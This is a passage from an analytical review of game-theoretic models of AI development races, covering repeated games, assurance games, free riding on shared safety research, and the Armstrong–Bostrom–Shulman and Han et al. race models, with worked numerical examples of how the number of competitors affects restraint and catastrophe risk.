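The analysis so far treats the race as a single decision, but governments and firms decide repeatedly, and a party that races today may be worse off later as a result.

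How much this deters a party depends on the weight it gives to the future. If the weight on the next round is 0.5, a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth 0.5 now, and a payoff of 1 in the round after that is worth 0.25. Suppose that all parties restrain themselves until one races, and that all of them race from the next round on. In the three-party game, the party that races first gains 1/3 at once and then loses 1 in every later round. At a weight of 0.25, the later losses are worth 0.25 + 0.0625 + … = 1/3 now, so the party breaks even. At any higher weight, it does better to restrain itself.

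Taylor works this out for any number of parties. When *r* is 2, the weight has to be at least

(*n* − 2)/(2*n* − 2)

which is 0.25 for three parties, 0.375 for five and 0.44 for ten. It never rises above 0.5, even for a thousand. So if parties care about the future at all seriously, numbers alone hardly stand in the way.

This is a surprisingly cheerful result, and it depends on some strong assumptions. The most important is instant detection. Everyone sees a breach as soon as the round ends, so a cheat enjoys only one round of advantage. Suppose it can race for four rounds before the others find out. The gain now lasts four times as long and the punishment starts later, and the weight that parties need rises steeply:

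| Parties | Weight needed if a breach shows after one round | Weight needed if it shows after four rounds | Weight needed to hold together the smallest cooperating coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.50 (two of three) |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.78 | 0.75 (three of five) |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.80 (six of ten) |

If a round is three months, the middle column describes parties that need a year to notice that one of them is secretly training a forbidden model. In the last column, detection is instant again, but parties outside the coalition race throughout. Taylor shows that a coalition can hold together under these conditions, but its members have less to lose if it collapses, so they need more patience than they would if everybody had joined.

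The parties must also threaten that all of them will race after a single breach. If the others would keep restraining themselves when one party raced, each party would want to be the one racing. Yet carrying out the threat hurts the parties that kept their word. If one of ten parties breaks the agreement, the other nine would get 0.8 each by continuing without it and nothing by punishing it. With three parties, the remaining two would get only 1/3 each by continuing. The threat is therefore harder to believe in a large group, where the remaining parties each lose more by carrying it out. Taylor regards a threat of endless punishment as implausible, or at least less plausible than a threat to punish for a fixed number of rounds.

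False alarms are another difficulty, since all the parties have to read each other's behaviour correctly and any false alarm would set off the punishment. If the chance of a false alarm about any given party is 2 per cent per round, the chance of at least one is about 6 per cent with three parties and 18 per cent with ten.

Finally, nobody can know which round is the last. If the competitors knew, they would all race in that round, because nobody could punish them afterward. They would then have no reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first.

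If these conditions hold, repetition can make a prisoner's dilemma resemble a stag hunt, as Jervis described. In Taylor's two-party model, each player chooses between always racing and restraining for as long as the other does. When both players care enough about the future, their payoffs have the same ranking as in an assurance game.

### An assurance game for many parties

Suppose each party gets 3 if all hold back. A party that races gets 2 whatever the others do, and a party that holds back gets 0 if anyone races. Let *q* be a party's estimate of the chance that all the others will hold back. Holding back is worth 3*q* on average and racing is worth 2, so the party will hold back only if *q* is above 2/3.

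The required confidence in the group as a whole is the same for any number of parties. What changes is how much trust in each rival it takes to get there. If a party is 90 per cent sure of each rival and judges them independently, its confidence in all of them is 0.9 multiplied by itself once for each rival after the first:

| Parties | Chance that all the others restrain, at 90% trust in each | Trust needed in each rival |
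|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 66.7% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 81.6% |
| 4 | 0.73 | 87.4% |
| 5 | 0.66 | 90.4% |
| 10 | 0.39 | 95.6% |

Four parties with 90 per cent trust in each other will show restraint, but five will race, even though nobody has become more hostile or greedy and all five still want the same outcome. If they all know how much trust there is, each of the five can also work out that the others will race, and so that its 90 per cent trust was too high.

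Whether rivals decide independently makes a large difference. If the other four all follow the same leader, or would all respond to the same warning, a party may need to judge only whether that leader will hold back or that warning will work. If it is 90 per cent confident of that, it will show restraint whether it has one rival or nine. But the rivals can also all abandon restraint at once.

The other assumption is that a single racer ruins restraint for everyone. Suppose instead that restraint among five parties is still worthwhile if one of them races. A party that is 90 per cent confident in each rival's restraint now needs only three of the other four to hold back, and the chance of that is 95 per cent. But if a group can tolerate one racer, several parties will hope to be that racer.

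Which version fits AI depends on the danger. If one uncontrolled superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, a single racer is enough to cause the disaster, and a small party matters as much as a large one. If the danger is losing a military balance, a weak racer may not matter.

### Which game is the AI race?

People who favour racing often have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives one by setting each economy's security equal to its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The paper treats defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and loss of control as a prospective one, and it leaves loss of control out of the payoff. Under that payoff, a party that slows down for safety loses however many rivals it has, so anyone who disputes this conclusion has to dispute the payoff.

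*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, models a race in which speeding up endangers both sides. Two identical countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. That country gets a payoff of *A*, and the other gets *B*. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still comes first with probability *x*, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for the harm from dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war.

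If its rival is already accelerating, a country will pay *c* anyway, so it may as well accelerate too. If its rival is holding back, accelerating improves its expected prize by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and costs it *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

When *c* is the larger of the two, Abraham and colleagues call the game a coordination game. Its payoffs are ranked as in an assurance game.

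Suppose that two countries are racing, that coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2, and that a country that accelerates alone has a 75 per cent chance of winning. Each country expects a prize of 6 if both keep to the baseline pace, and accelerating alone raises that to 8. If the shared danger lowers its payoff by 1, a country that accelerates alone gets 7, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the danger lowers its payoff by 3, it gets 5, and restraint is better as long as the other country restrains too.

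The RAND report shows what the countries would have to believe for the race to be a prisoner's dilemma, but despite its title, it does not show that the race is one. Both countries would have to share these beliefs, because in the model they have the same information and the same view of the risks.

Abraham and colleagues extend the game to repeated rounds, any of which might produce AGI and end the game. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round and careful development brings good, steady returns. The chance that the game continues plays the same role as the weight on the future in Taylor's model. Parties that think AGI is very close expect few future rounds, so the threat of a later race does little to restrain them.

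Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a firmer conclusion about artificial superintelligence, arguing that the assumptions used to justify an American race make racing a bad idea. They accept these assumptions for the sake of argument: the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and states understand this and put their own survival first.

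A project that could cancel out other countries' nuclear deterrents would give those countries a reason to attack it before it was finished. An advantage that decisive would probably require a very sudden jump in capability, which is also when losing control is most likely. Even if the winner kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's democracy. A state that recognized these risks would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and would race only if it expected somebody else to. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, which is another name for an assurance game.

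Rendall and co-authors think a race would be so much worse than restraint that a state needs only modest confidence in its rival to restrain, and that verification can be far from perfect. Their table gives each state 10 if both restrain and 1 if both race. The printed payoffs for a lone racer and a lone restrainer are the wrong way round for a trust dilemma. If the lone racer gets 2 and the lone restrainer 0, as their argument requires, a state should restrain when it is more than 11 per cent confident that the other will. That threshold depends on the 10, which reflects their judgement of how bad a race would be, not a measurement. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), two of Rendall's co-authors also dispute that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that racing carries large risks, that its rewards may be overestimated, and that it makes rivals more likely to race.

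The two studies disagree more about the size of the danger than about the structure of the game. In RAND's terms, Katzke and Futerman are saying that *c* is very large, partly because it includes a war that might start before anyone wins.

### Adding a third competitor to both arguments

Both models have two players, and Abraham and colleagues leave adding more to future work. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a two-player study of a moratorium on superintelligence, does the same. It predicts, based on earlier work rather than its own results, that more players would narrow the conditions under which a moratorium is rational.

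A rough extension of the RAND game suggests that a third country adds little to the temptation to race first. Suppose that a country that accelerates is three times as likely to win as each country that doesn't. Against one rival, accelerating alone raises its chance of winning from 50 to 75 per cent. Against two, the chance rises from 33 to 60 per cent, and against four, from 20 to about 43 per cent. The gain is always between 23 and 27 percentage points, so if the prize and the danger are unchanged, adding rivals usually doesn't change whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game.

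Adding a third country has a larger effect on how much trust each country needs in its rivals. In the example where the danger lowers a country's payoff by 3, a country with one rival needs to be two-thirds confident that the rival will hold back. With two rivals, it needs about 82 per cent confidence in each, nearly the same as in the simple assurance game.

*The Manhattan Trap* allows for restraint among more parties because its threshold is so low. If one racer is enough to end restraint, the corrected payoffs would still sustain it among as many as 21 parties, given 90 per cent trust in each rival. That maximum would fall quickly if the gap between the payoffs for restraint and racing were smaller.

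Katzke and Futerman's own worked example is more fragile. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It goes ahead because it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it considers that outcome as bad as losing control.

Suppose that inspections cut to 4 per cent the chance that any given rival will build it. With one rival, holding back is clearly safer. With two, the chance that at least one builds it is about 8 per cent, still below the 10 per cent threshold. With three, it is about 11.5 per cent, and the United States goes ahead again. Verification that is good enough for one rival may therefore not be good enough for three, even if it works equally well on each.

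More competitors could also weaken the case for racing. Katzke and Futerman point out that a decisive military advantage has to hold against every plausible coalition of other states and their AI systems. This is harder to achieve when several competitors are close behind. Each additional nuclear-armed state might also attack an AI project that frightened it. These considerations would affect the race only if governments recognized them.

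Competitors may see the risks of a race differently. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks the same way, and Katzke and Futerman assume that states are well informed. Among five competitors, four might believe a race would probably end in disaster for everyone, while the fifth believes it can win safely. The fifth is playing a prisoner's dilemma and will race whatever the others do. The other four are in an assurance game, and if one racer is enough to make restraint pointless, they will race too.

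## Theory: why parties free ride on one another's safety work

The danger of a disaster depends on how much each party spends on safety, as well as on whether the parties race, which was the only factor in the games so far. Some of that safety spending protects people who contributed nothing to it.

### Whose safety the work protects

Published research on how to control AI systems is a public good, like the sea wall, and so is a good published test for dangerous capabilities. Other work protects outsiders even if the details stay secret. A lab that stops its model from copying itself onto other people's computers, or from helping someone design a pathogen, makes people in every country safer, including the staff of rival labs. By contrast, a bank that trains its chatbot not to misquote interest rates mainly protects itself and its customers.

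Some safety work benefits both the party that does it and others. Guarding a model against theft, for example, protects the owner's investment and keeps the model away from criminals. When the owner sets its security budget, it has strong reason to consider its investment but much less reason to consider the crimes that security would prevent.

Economists would expect the parties to do too little of the safety work that helps others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that exploratory safety research is probably in short supply because the developer pays large upfront costs while much of the benefit goes to others. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that the harm from an AI system may fall on third parties, sometimes outside the country where it was built.

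### Each party counts one *n*th of the good it does

Suppose that *n* parties face a shared risk and each chooses an amount of safety effort, *e*. Each unit of effort lowers the probability of disaster by *b*, whoever makes it. A disaster costs each party *L*. Effort costs *ce*²/2, so every further unit is more expensive than the last. (Here *c* measures the cost of effort, not the shared danger in the RAND game.)

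One more unit of effort saves the party *bL* on average and costs it *ce*. A party acting alone stops when the two are equal, at

*e* = *bL*/*c*

The same unit also saves every other party *bL*. If the parties chose together, they would count all of these savings, and each would do

*e* = *nbL*/*c*

This is *n* times as much. Each party acting alone does too little because it counts only one *n*th of the good it does.

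For example, suppose there are five parties, each unit of effort lowers the risk by one percentage point, *L* is 1,000 and *c* is 10. Each party does 1 unit if it chooses alone, but 5 units if they all choose together. If the risk starts at 30 per cent, separate choices lower it to 25 per cent and a joint choice lowers it to 5 per cent. Including the cost of the effort, each party expects to lose 255 if they choose separately and 175 if they choose together.

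The joint choice is hard to keep. If the other four do 5 units each, the fifth saves 120 by dropping back to 1 and loses only 40 from the extra risk. The other four also lose 40 each, but the fifth party doesn't bear those losses.

In this model, each party still does 1 unit of safety work when more parties join, because a unit is worth the same however much the others have done. The shortfall grows because the missing work would have protected more people. If the first few units do most of the good, a party has less reason to work when others are already working, so it does less.

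*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much this kind of undercounting might affect speed. In the model, three labs each count only a third of the danger their own speed adds. If nothing else hurries them, the probability of catastrophe is 12 per cent, compared with 6 per cent under a common rule. If they also compete for a commercial prize, the probability rises to 75 per cent.

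Undercounting matters more than these figures suggest, because it also magnifies the effect of competition. If the labs competed for the prize but counted the full danger of their own speed, the probability would be 33 per cent. Gan takes the 75 per cent from another group's scenario and holds safety effort fixed, so these figures are illustrations rather than forecasts. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms may still race even if safety research advances almost as fast as the maximum possible rate of AI progress.

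### When one failure is enough

Suppose instead that each party has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster that harms everyone, and that their failures are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is then 9.8 per cent with two parties, 14.3 per cent with three and 22.6 per cent with five. To keep the combined risk at 5 per cent with five parties, each would have to cut its risk to about 1 per cent.

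Careless rivals also make a party's own care less valuable. If four rivals each have a 5 per cent chance of failing, a party that cuts its own risk from 5 per cent to zero lowers the shared risk by 4.1 percentage points. If the rivals each have a 30 per cent chance, the same work lowers it by only 1.2 points, because one of them will probably cause a disaster anyway. A party may therefore give up on safety work because its rivals are careless, which is different from free riding on the work of careful ones.

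It is a strong assumption that the systems fail independently. Bengio and colleagues warn that systems from different developers may share vulnerabilities because they process information in similar ways. If all five fail together or not at all, the chance of a disaster is 5 per cent rather than 22.6 per cent, but a disaster would leave no sound system to help contain the others.

The sum also assumes that a newcomer adds its own 5 per cent without changing anyone else's. A newcomer might take over projects the others would have run, or the others might become more cautious. In Gan's examples with up to five labs, total risk still rises with the number of labs when each brings a fixed danger of its own, even when the labs do less capability research as more join.

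### Sum, weakest link and best shot

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the total amount of a public good is not always the sum of what people contribute. The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the idea to computer systems and illustrated it with a city wall. The city's safety might depend on the combined work of all the builders, on the height of the wall at its lowest point, or, if there are several walls, on the height of the highest one.

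Suppose that five parties put in 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1 units of safety effort:

| How efforts combine | Safety that all five get | Gain if the most careful party adds a unit | Gain if the least careful party adds a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Weakest link | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Best shot | 10 | 1 | 0 |

When research builds up piece by piece, as with a shared collection of safety tests, the total is roughly the sum of each party's effort. In Varian's model, each party's cost per unit of effort is constant, so the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others free ride. If the parties are identical, adding more of them doesn't change their total effort, but it increases the total they would choose if they decided together.

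The party that does the safety work may not be the one that could do it most cheaply. A government that is very worried about AI might pay for research that a leading lab could have done for half the price. A party can also gain by publicly committing to do no safety work before the others act. This may leave the work to a party that cares less about it, in which case less safety work is done in total.

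When safety depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, somebody therefore has to pay for benefits that go to others. Public grants do this directly. Under Varian's alternative, if the system fails, the party that could have reduced the risk most cheaply pays a fine equal to everyone else's losses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that compulsory insurance could have a similar effect. If AI firms had to buy cover from an insurer they owned together, they would in effect be funding safety research jointly.

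When several parties own equally dangerous models, protection against theft is closer to a weakest link, because a thief can steal from whoever has the worst security. Nobody gains by free riding in the usual way, since a party that falls behind makes itself less safe too. But a party that cannot or will not keep up lowers everyone's protection. In the table, 15 of the 20 units of effort add no protection because the fifth party has put in only 1.

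When safety depends on the weakest link, identical parties face an assurance game. They could settle at any common level of effort from zero up to a maximum, which is the level they would choose together. Varian shows that this holds for any number of parties. If the parties are unequal, the one with the least to gain relative to its costs limits everybody. A larger group is more likely to include a very weak member, so its systems tend to become less reliable as it grows. When safety depends on the sum of their efforts, the systems tend to become more reliable as the group grows, because a larger group is also more likely to include a very capable member.

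When a system is only as secure as its weakest party, Varian's remedy is a standard of care. If the system fails, any party that fell below the standard pays for the others' losses, and a party that met it owes nothing. This helps only if the weakest party can meet the standard and a court can make it pay. If that party is too poor or inexperienced to meet the standard, the others should put any additional resources into its security rather than their own. A party that could meet the standard but refuses needs some other inducement, and courts may be unable to make a foreign government pay.

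Few dangers fit the weakest-link model exactly. The earlier example, with independent failures, is a milder case because a careful party still reduces the risk a little when its rivals are careless.

Finding a reliable way to control superintelligence might be a best-shot problem. If one party finds a method and shares it, less successful attempts add nothing, so everyone would like somebody else to do the search. Hirshleifer concluded that parties fall furthest short of the ideal amount of a public good under best shot and least short under a weakest link. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found that subjects also free rode most under best shot and least under a weakest link. In Varian's model, best shot gives the same result as adding the parties' efforts together, because only one party works in either case.

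An obvious remedy is to fund safety work on condition that the recipients share what they find. Because nobody knows in advance which approach will work, paying for several attempts may be sensible, even though all but one will turn out to be unnecessary. If five teams each have an independent 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67 per cent. The sharing condition matters as much as the money, because a lab that could use the method to get ahead would be tempted to keep it secret.

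### Why the largest ally pays the most

In the mid-1960s the United States spent a much larger share of its income on defence than most of its NATO allies did, although several of them were closer to the Soviet Union. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, explained this by the size of the countries rather than by American generosity. Deterrence protects all the allies at once, and a country twice as large gets about twice as much benefit from it. The largest ally therefore still wants to buy more defence when the others are satisfied with what they have.

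Suppose a large country would buy 10 units of defence on its own and a small one would buy 4. Once they are allies, the large country's 10 units already give the small one more than the 4 it would have bought, so it buys nothing. Even if the small country spends some of the money it saves on more defence, it still pays less than its share.

Olson and Zeckhauser checked this against figures for 14 NATO members. The United States spent 9.0 per cent of its national product on defence, Germany 5.5 per cent and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. Countries with larger economies tended to spend a larger share (rank correlation 0.49, statistically significant). This is modest support from a single alliance, and the figures cover all defence spending, including forces that countries kept for their own purposes.

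Portugal was an exception to this pattern. It had one of the smallest economies in NATO but spent 7.7 per cent on defence, largely because it was fighting to keep its colonies. Its army served Portuguese aims and strengthened the alliance as a by-product. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that an alliance whose members distrust each other may have larger forces, because each member has private reasons to arm. They also expected the pattern to disappear in an all-out war. Britain, for example, did not reduce its war effort between 1941 and 1944, even though American mobilization was giving it more and more protection.

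In *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons*, Zeckhauser (2015) recalls that he and Olson were asked for an argument that would persuade the allies to pay more. They disappointed their superiors by finding that the United States was getting as much help as it should expect.

The argument applies best to published safety research. A large country has more people and wealth to protect from an AI disaster, so it might pay for research that smaller countries then use for free. The argument fits firms less well. A large AI developer has more money at stake than a small one, but its owners and staff have only one life each to lose. The largest developer may also have the most to lose by slowing down. AI developers are also trying to beat one another, unlike NATO members, who wanted their allies to be strong.

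The parties with the most to lose may also be unable to do the safety work. A populous country with no advanced AI industry would suffer greatly in a disaster, but it can't make a foreign lab's model safer. And when safety depends on the weakest link, even a very generous leader can only make up for a laggard's poor security by improving it.

Inequality also makes it harder to agree on who should do what. Zeckhauser imagines four farmers who each graze four sheep on a common that can feed only twelve. Cutting back to three sheep each is an obvious compromise. But if one farmer has three sheep, another has six, a third keeps a larger breed and the fourth has an elephant, each can name a principle of fairness that favours him, and they may never agree. Competitors in AI could have the same argument about limits on computing power. A newcomer would prefer to hold everyone to the same amount,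 while the current leader would prefer to cut everyone's by the same percentage.

### When safety pays for itself

If a developer gets enough private benefit from its safety work, others are protected without paying for it. The example of Portugal's army suggests this objection to the whole argument.

In the basic model, suppose that a party that causes a disaster also suffers a private loss, *D*, from lawsuits and lost customers, and that each unit of its effort also lowers its chance of causing one by *b*. It then puts in *b*(*L* + *D*)/*c* units of effort. With five parties, *D* has to be four times *L* to bring a party up to the level that all five would choose together. That equals the combined losses of the other four, which is also the amount of Varian's fine.

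Even a smaller private loss gives a firm some reason to invest in safety. But a firm can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of bankruptcy deters it no more from a disaster that kills millions than from one just large enough to ruin it. The law may not make the firm pay even that much. Bengio and colleagues report that it is unclear how well existing liability rules suit general-purpose AI, partly because victims may struggle to trace harm to a design choice and several companies may share responsibility for it.

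Customers can punish smaller failures more reliably. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that releasing a risky model could damage a company's reputation, which might give the company stronger reasons to invest in safety than short-term competition would suggest. It also said direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms. For example, the firms might be travel agencies that use the model as a chatbot and lose money and goodwill when it gives customers bad legal advice. The supplier first decides how much to spend on making the model safer. It then negotiates a fee with each agency, and the agencies decide how much further safety training to pay for.

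Competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than would be best for the industry's total profit. An agency whose chatbot causes fewer costly accidents can take business from the others. When five agencies offer fairly similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), a given cost reduction is worth about 2.3 times as much to an agency that achieves it alone as it is to each agency when all five achieve it. With two agencies, the ratio is about 1.3. This is the reverse of the public-good model, where each party gains only part of the benefit of its own safety work.

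More competition does not always improve safety, however. As more agencies join, each sells less and spends less on its own safety training. The supplier has a reason to spend more, because the same improvement now serves more customers. But it may still spend too little, since it negotiates with the agencies one at a time and its fees capture only part of what they gain. The agencies as a group would pay more for a safer model, but no single agency has reason to pay for an improvement its competitors would also get. Tsoy finds that audits, fines and subsidies could each raise safety spending, although strict rules might make the supplier leave the market.

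These results are theoretical, and Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. The agencies pay for safety because accidents happen often enough to cost them money and because customers can tell whose chatbot was at fault. Neither reason applies to a disaster that has never happened and might kill the customers. Some training, such as teaching a model to refuse harmful requests, may reduce both kinds of danger. But a travel agency has little reason to pay extra for a model that won't help a stranger in another country make a weapon.

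## Theory: race models in which safety costs speed

Parties may also skimp on safety to gain speed, even when none of them relies on another's safety work. In most models of this tradeoff, an extra competitor makes the race more dangerous, though the reason differs between models. In a few cases, the extra competitor makes the race safer.

### The highest score wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a model that several later ones build on. In it, a number of teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

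For example, a team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.5 scores 0.3 and loses to a team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.4. The less capable team wins because it takes fewer precautions, and its AI has an 80 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Teams don't care who wins when *e* is 0, and consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

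Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the best team is ahead of the second-best by a gap of *d*. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the second team can overtake it only by going below *s* − *d*. It would then own an AI that works with a probability of just under *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. So it will overtake if

*s* − *d* > (1 − *e*)*s*

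which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of *d*/*e*, up to the maximum of 1, and no more. If enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead, its safety level is 0.3 and a disaster is 70 per cent likely. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.6. A leader with no lead at all takes no precautions.

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because it narrows the average gap in capability between the best team and the second-best. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the average gap with *n* teams is 1/(*n* + 1), which is 1/3 for two teams and 1/6 for five. At an enmity of 1, the winner's safety level equals the gap, so the chance of a disaster rises from 67 per cent with two teams to 83 per cent with five.

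Only the top two teams matter in this version. A newcomer that ranks third changes nothing, because it doesn't threaten the leader. One that ranks second shrinks the gap between the top two, while one that comes first by a wide margin makes the race safer.

### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also considered two cases in which teams know less. In one, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, so all choose the same safety level. Reducing safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the danger this adds matters only if that team wins, which has a probability of 1/*n* with *n* teams. The teams therefore settle at a safety level of *µ*/(*en*). If *µ* and *e* are both 1, this is 0.5 with two teams and 0.2 with five.

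In the other case, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A strong team expects to win anyway, so it takes more care than a weak one. Its safety level is

*c*/(*en* − *e* + 1)

up to the maximum of 1. Extra teams now have two effects. The bottom of the fraction grows, so a team of any given capability takes less care. But the winner is the best of a larger field, so it is likely to be more capable, and capable teams are the careful ones.

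Which effect is larger depends on *µ*, which measures how much capability matters compared with skimping. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two examples:

| What each team knows | Two teams (*µ* = 2, *e* = 1) | Five teams (*µ* = 2, *e* = 1) | Two teams (*µ* = 5, *e* = 0.5) | Five teams (*µ* = 5, *e* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 3% | 1% |
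| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

In the second example, extra teams make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability. A team skimps on safety only if its capability is below 1.5 when there are two teams, or below 3 when there are five. With five teams, the most capable team is rarely below 3, and is usually close to 3 when it is. This exception arises only when capability matters so much that the danger is already small. Armstrong and colleagues think encouraging teams to merge would usually be the most useful way to change the number of teams.

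The table also shows that information can raise the danger, a result they call surprising. In these two examples, the race is never more dangerous than when teams know everyone's capability, and never safer than when they know nothing. At low enmity and a low *µ*, however, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) traced this result partly to the rule that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. In their two-team model, luck also affects who wins, but it matters less as a parameter called decisiveness rises. A team whose score is 0.1 higher has a 62 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 5 and an 88 per cent chance when it is 20. The original model is the limit in which decisiveness is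 infinite.

Telling teams about each other's capabilities now has two effects. Teams that learn they are far apart compete less, and teams that learn they are close skimp on safety. When luck matters a lot, skimping improves a team's chances less, and the first effect is larger. In one example, with *µ* at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if decisiveness is above about 6. Teams that know nothing are still at least as safe as teams with private or public knowledge.

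In Emery and colleagues' model, the loser's AI can also cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous as the risk depends more on the loser's safety level, up to an equal share with the winner's. This is because the loser is usually the less capable team, which skimps more on safety, and because each team can free ride on the other's precautions.

They solved the model only for two teams, but luck probably makes a third team more important. In the original model, where capabilities are public, the leader can ignore the third-place team. If any team could win by luck, the leader has to consider all of them, and a third team that loses may still cause a disaster.

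### One unsafe team takes the prize

Teams may copy whoever seems to be doing well instead of calculating their best choice in advance. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modelled a race this way in *To regulate or not*, and researchers have since tried the model out on people and on language models.

In the version for many teams, *N* of them race over a number of rounds. In each round they divide a market worth *b* in proportion to their speed. A safe team moves at speed 1 and pays a cost of *c* for its precautions. An unsafe team pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, *s*. (Here *s* is a speed, not a safety level.) If *k* of the teams are safe, the payoffs for the round are:

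- for each safe team, *b*/(*k* + *s*(*N* − *k*)) − *c*
- for each unsafe team, *sb*/(*k* + *s*(*N* − *k*))

In each round, there is also some chance that the unsafe teams are caught. If they are, they earn nothing for that round, and the safe teams divide the whole market. For simplicity, either all the unsafe teams are caught or none are.

Suppose five teams compete for a market worth 6. Precautions cost each team 1, and teams that skip them are one and a half times as fast. If every team takes precautions, each gets 6/5 − 1 = 0.2. If one team skips them and nobody notices, it gets 1.64 and the others get 0.09 each. If all five skip them, each gets 1.2.

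The first team to finish also wins a large prize, which teams share if they finish together. An unsafe team finishes sooner, but with probability *p* it suffers a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. Each team follows one of three strategies: always be safe, always be unsafe, or start out safe and turn unsafe once another team in its group has done so. Teams tend to copy strategies that earn more, though they occasionally make mistakes or experiment. Han and colleagues calculate which strategy the population ends up using most of the time.

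In a short race the prize matters far more than the market. Safe teams win it only if all *N* teams in the group are safe, and then each gets 1/*N* of it. An unsafe team always wins a share, because it has to divide the prize only with other unsafe teams. It gets all of it if it is the only one, half if there are two, and so on down to 1/*N*. These shares add up to

*H* = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*

The unsafe team also collects its winnings *s* times as fast, but keeps them only with probability 1 − *p*. To find which strategy spreads more easily, the model gives every possible mix of teams equal weight. Safe behaviour wins out if 1/*N* is greater than (1 − *p*)*sH*, or

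*p* > 1 − 1/(*NHs*)

When unsafe teams are one and a half times as fast, the chance of a setback has to be above 78 per cent to keep two teams acting safely. That threshold rises to 88 per cent with three teams and 94 per cent with five.

The teams would all be better off safe if the chance were above 1 − 1/*s*, or 33 per cent, however many of them there were. Between the two thresholds, teams race unsafely although they would gain more by all being safe. This range runs from 33 to 78 per cent with two teams and from 33 to 94 per cent with five. An extra team widens it because one unsafe team is enough to take the prize from everyone else, and a larger group is more likely to contain one.

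This result depends on second place being worth nothing. If a slow, careful firm could still sell a good product after a rival had won, it would have more reason to stay careful. The model also treats all teams as equally able, so a small newcomer can make the race less safe as easily as a large one.

In a long race the prize is too far off to matter much, and teams live on what they earn from the market. Adding teams changes even what is best for them as a group, because they share a market of fixed size but each has to pay for its own precautions. In the example with a market of 6 and no chance of discovery, two teams are better off both being safe if the chance of a setback is above 33 per cent. For five teams the chance has to be above 83 per cent, because their precautions would use up five-sixths of their combined earnings.

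Han and colleagues therefore warn that regulation can do harm in a long race, and that it would sometimes be better to encourage risk-taking. But they measure welfare as the teams' average payoff, which doesn't count people outside the race who could be harmed by a setback. Their conclusion may suit cases where the only harm is a financial loss to the developer.

The main results also assume that only the unsafe team suffers the setback. If the setback also hurts safe teams, the thresholds for a short race stay the same, because safe teams racing against an unsafe one had no prize to lose. In a long race, unsafe behaviour becomes more common. Even in this version, an unsafe team loses nothing from another unsafe team's setback, and the chance that safe teams suffer is the same whether they have one unsafe rival or four. The model therefore probably understates how much an extra team adds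 to a shared risk.

In the long race, a team that turns unsafe in response to others should face setbacks like any other unsafe team, but the printed payoffs leave out those setbacks. This makes the conditional strategy look better than it should.

### Three labs that share a catastrophe

Gan's November 2026 working paper quantifies how much competition speeds firms up. In its model, a catastrophe harms every lab, whichever one causes it. The race covers a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

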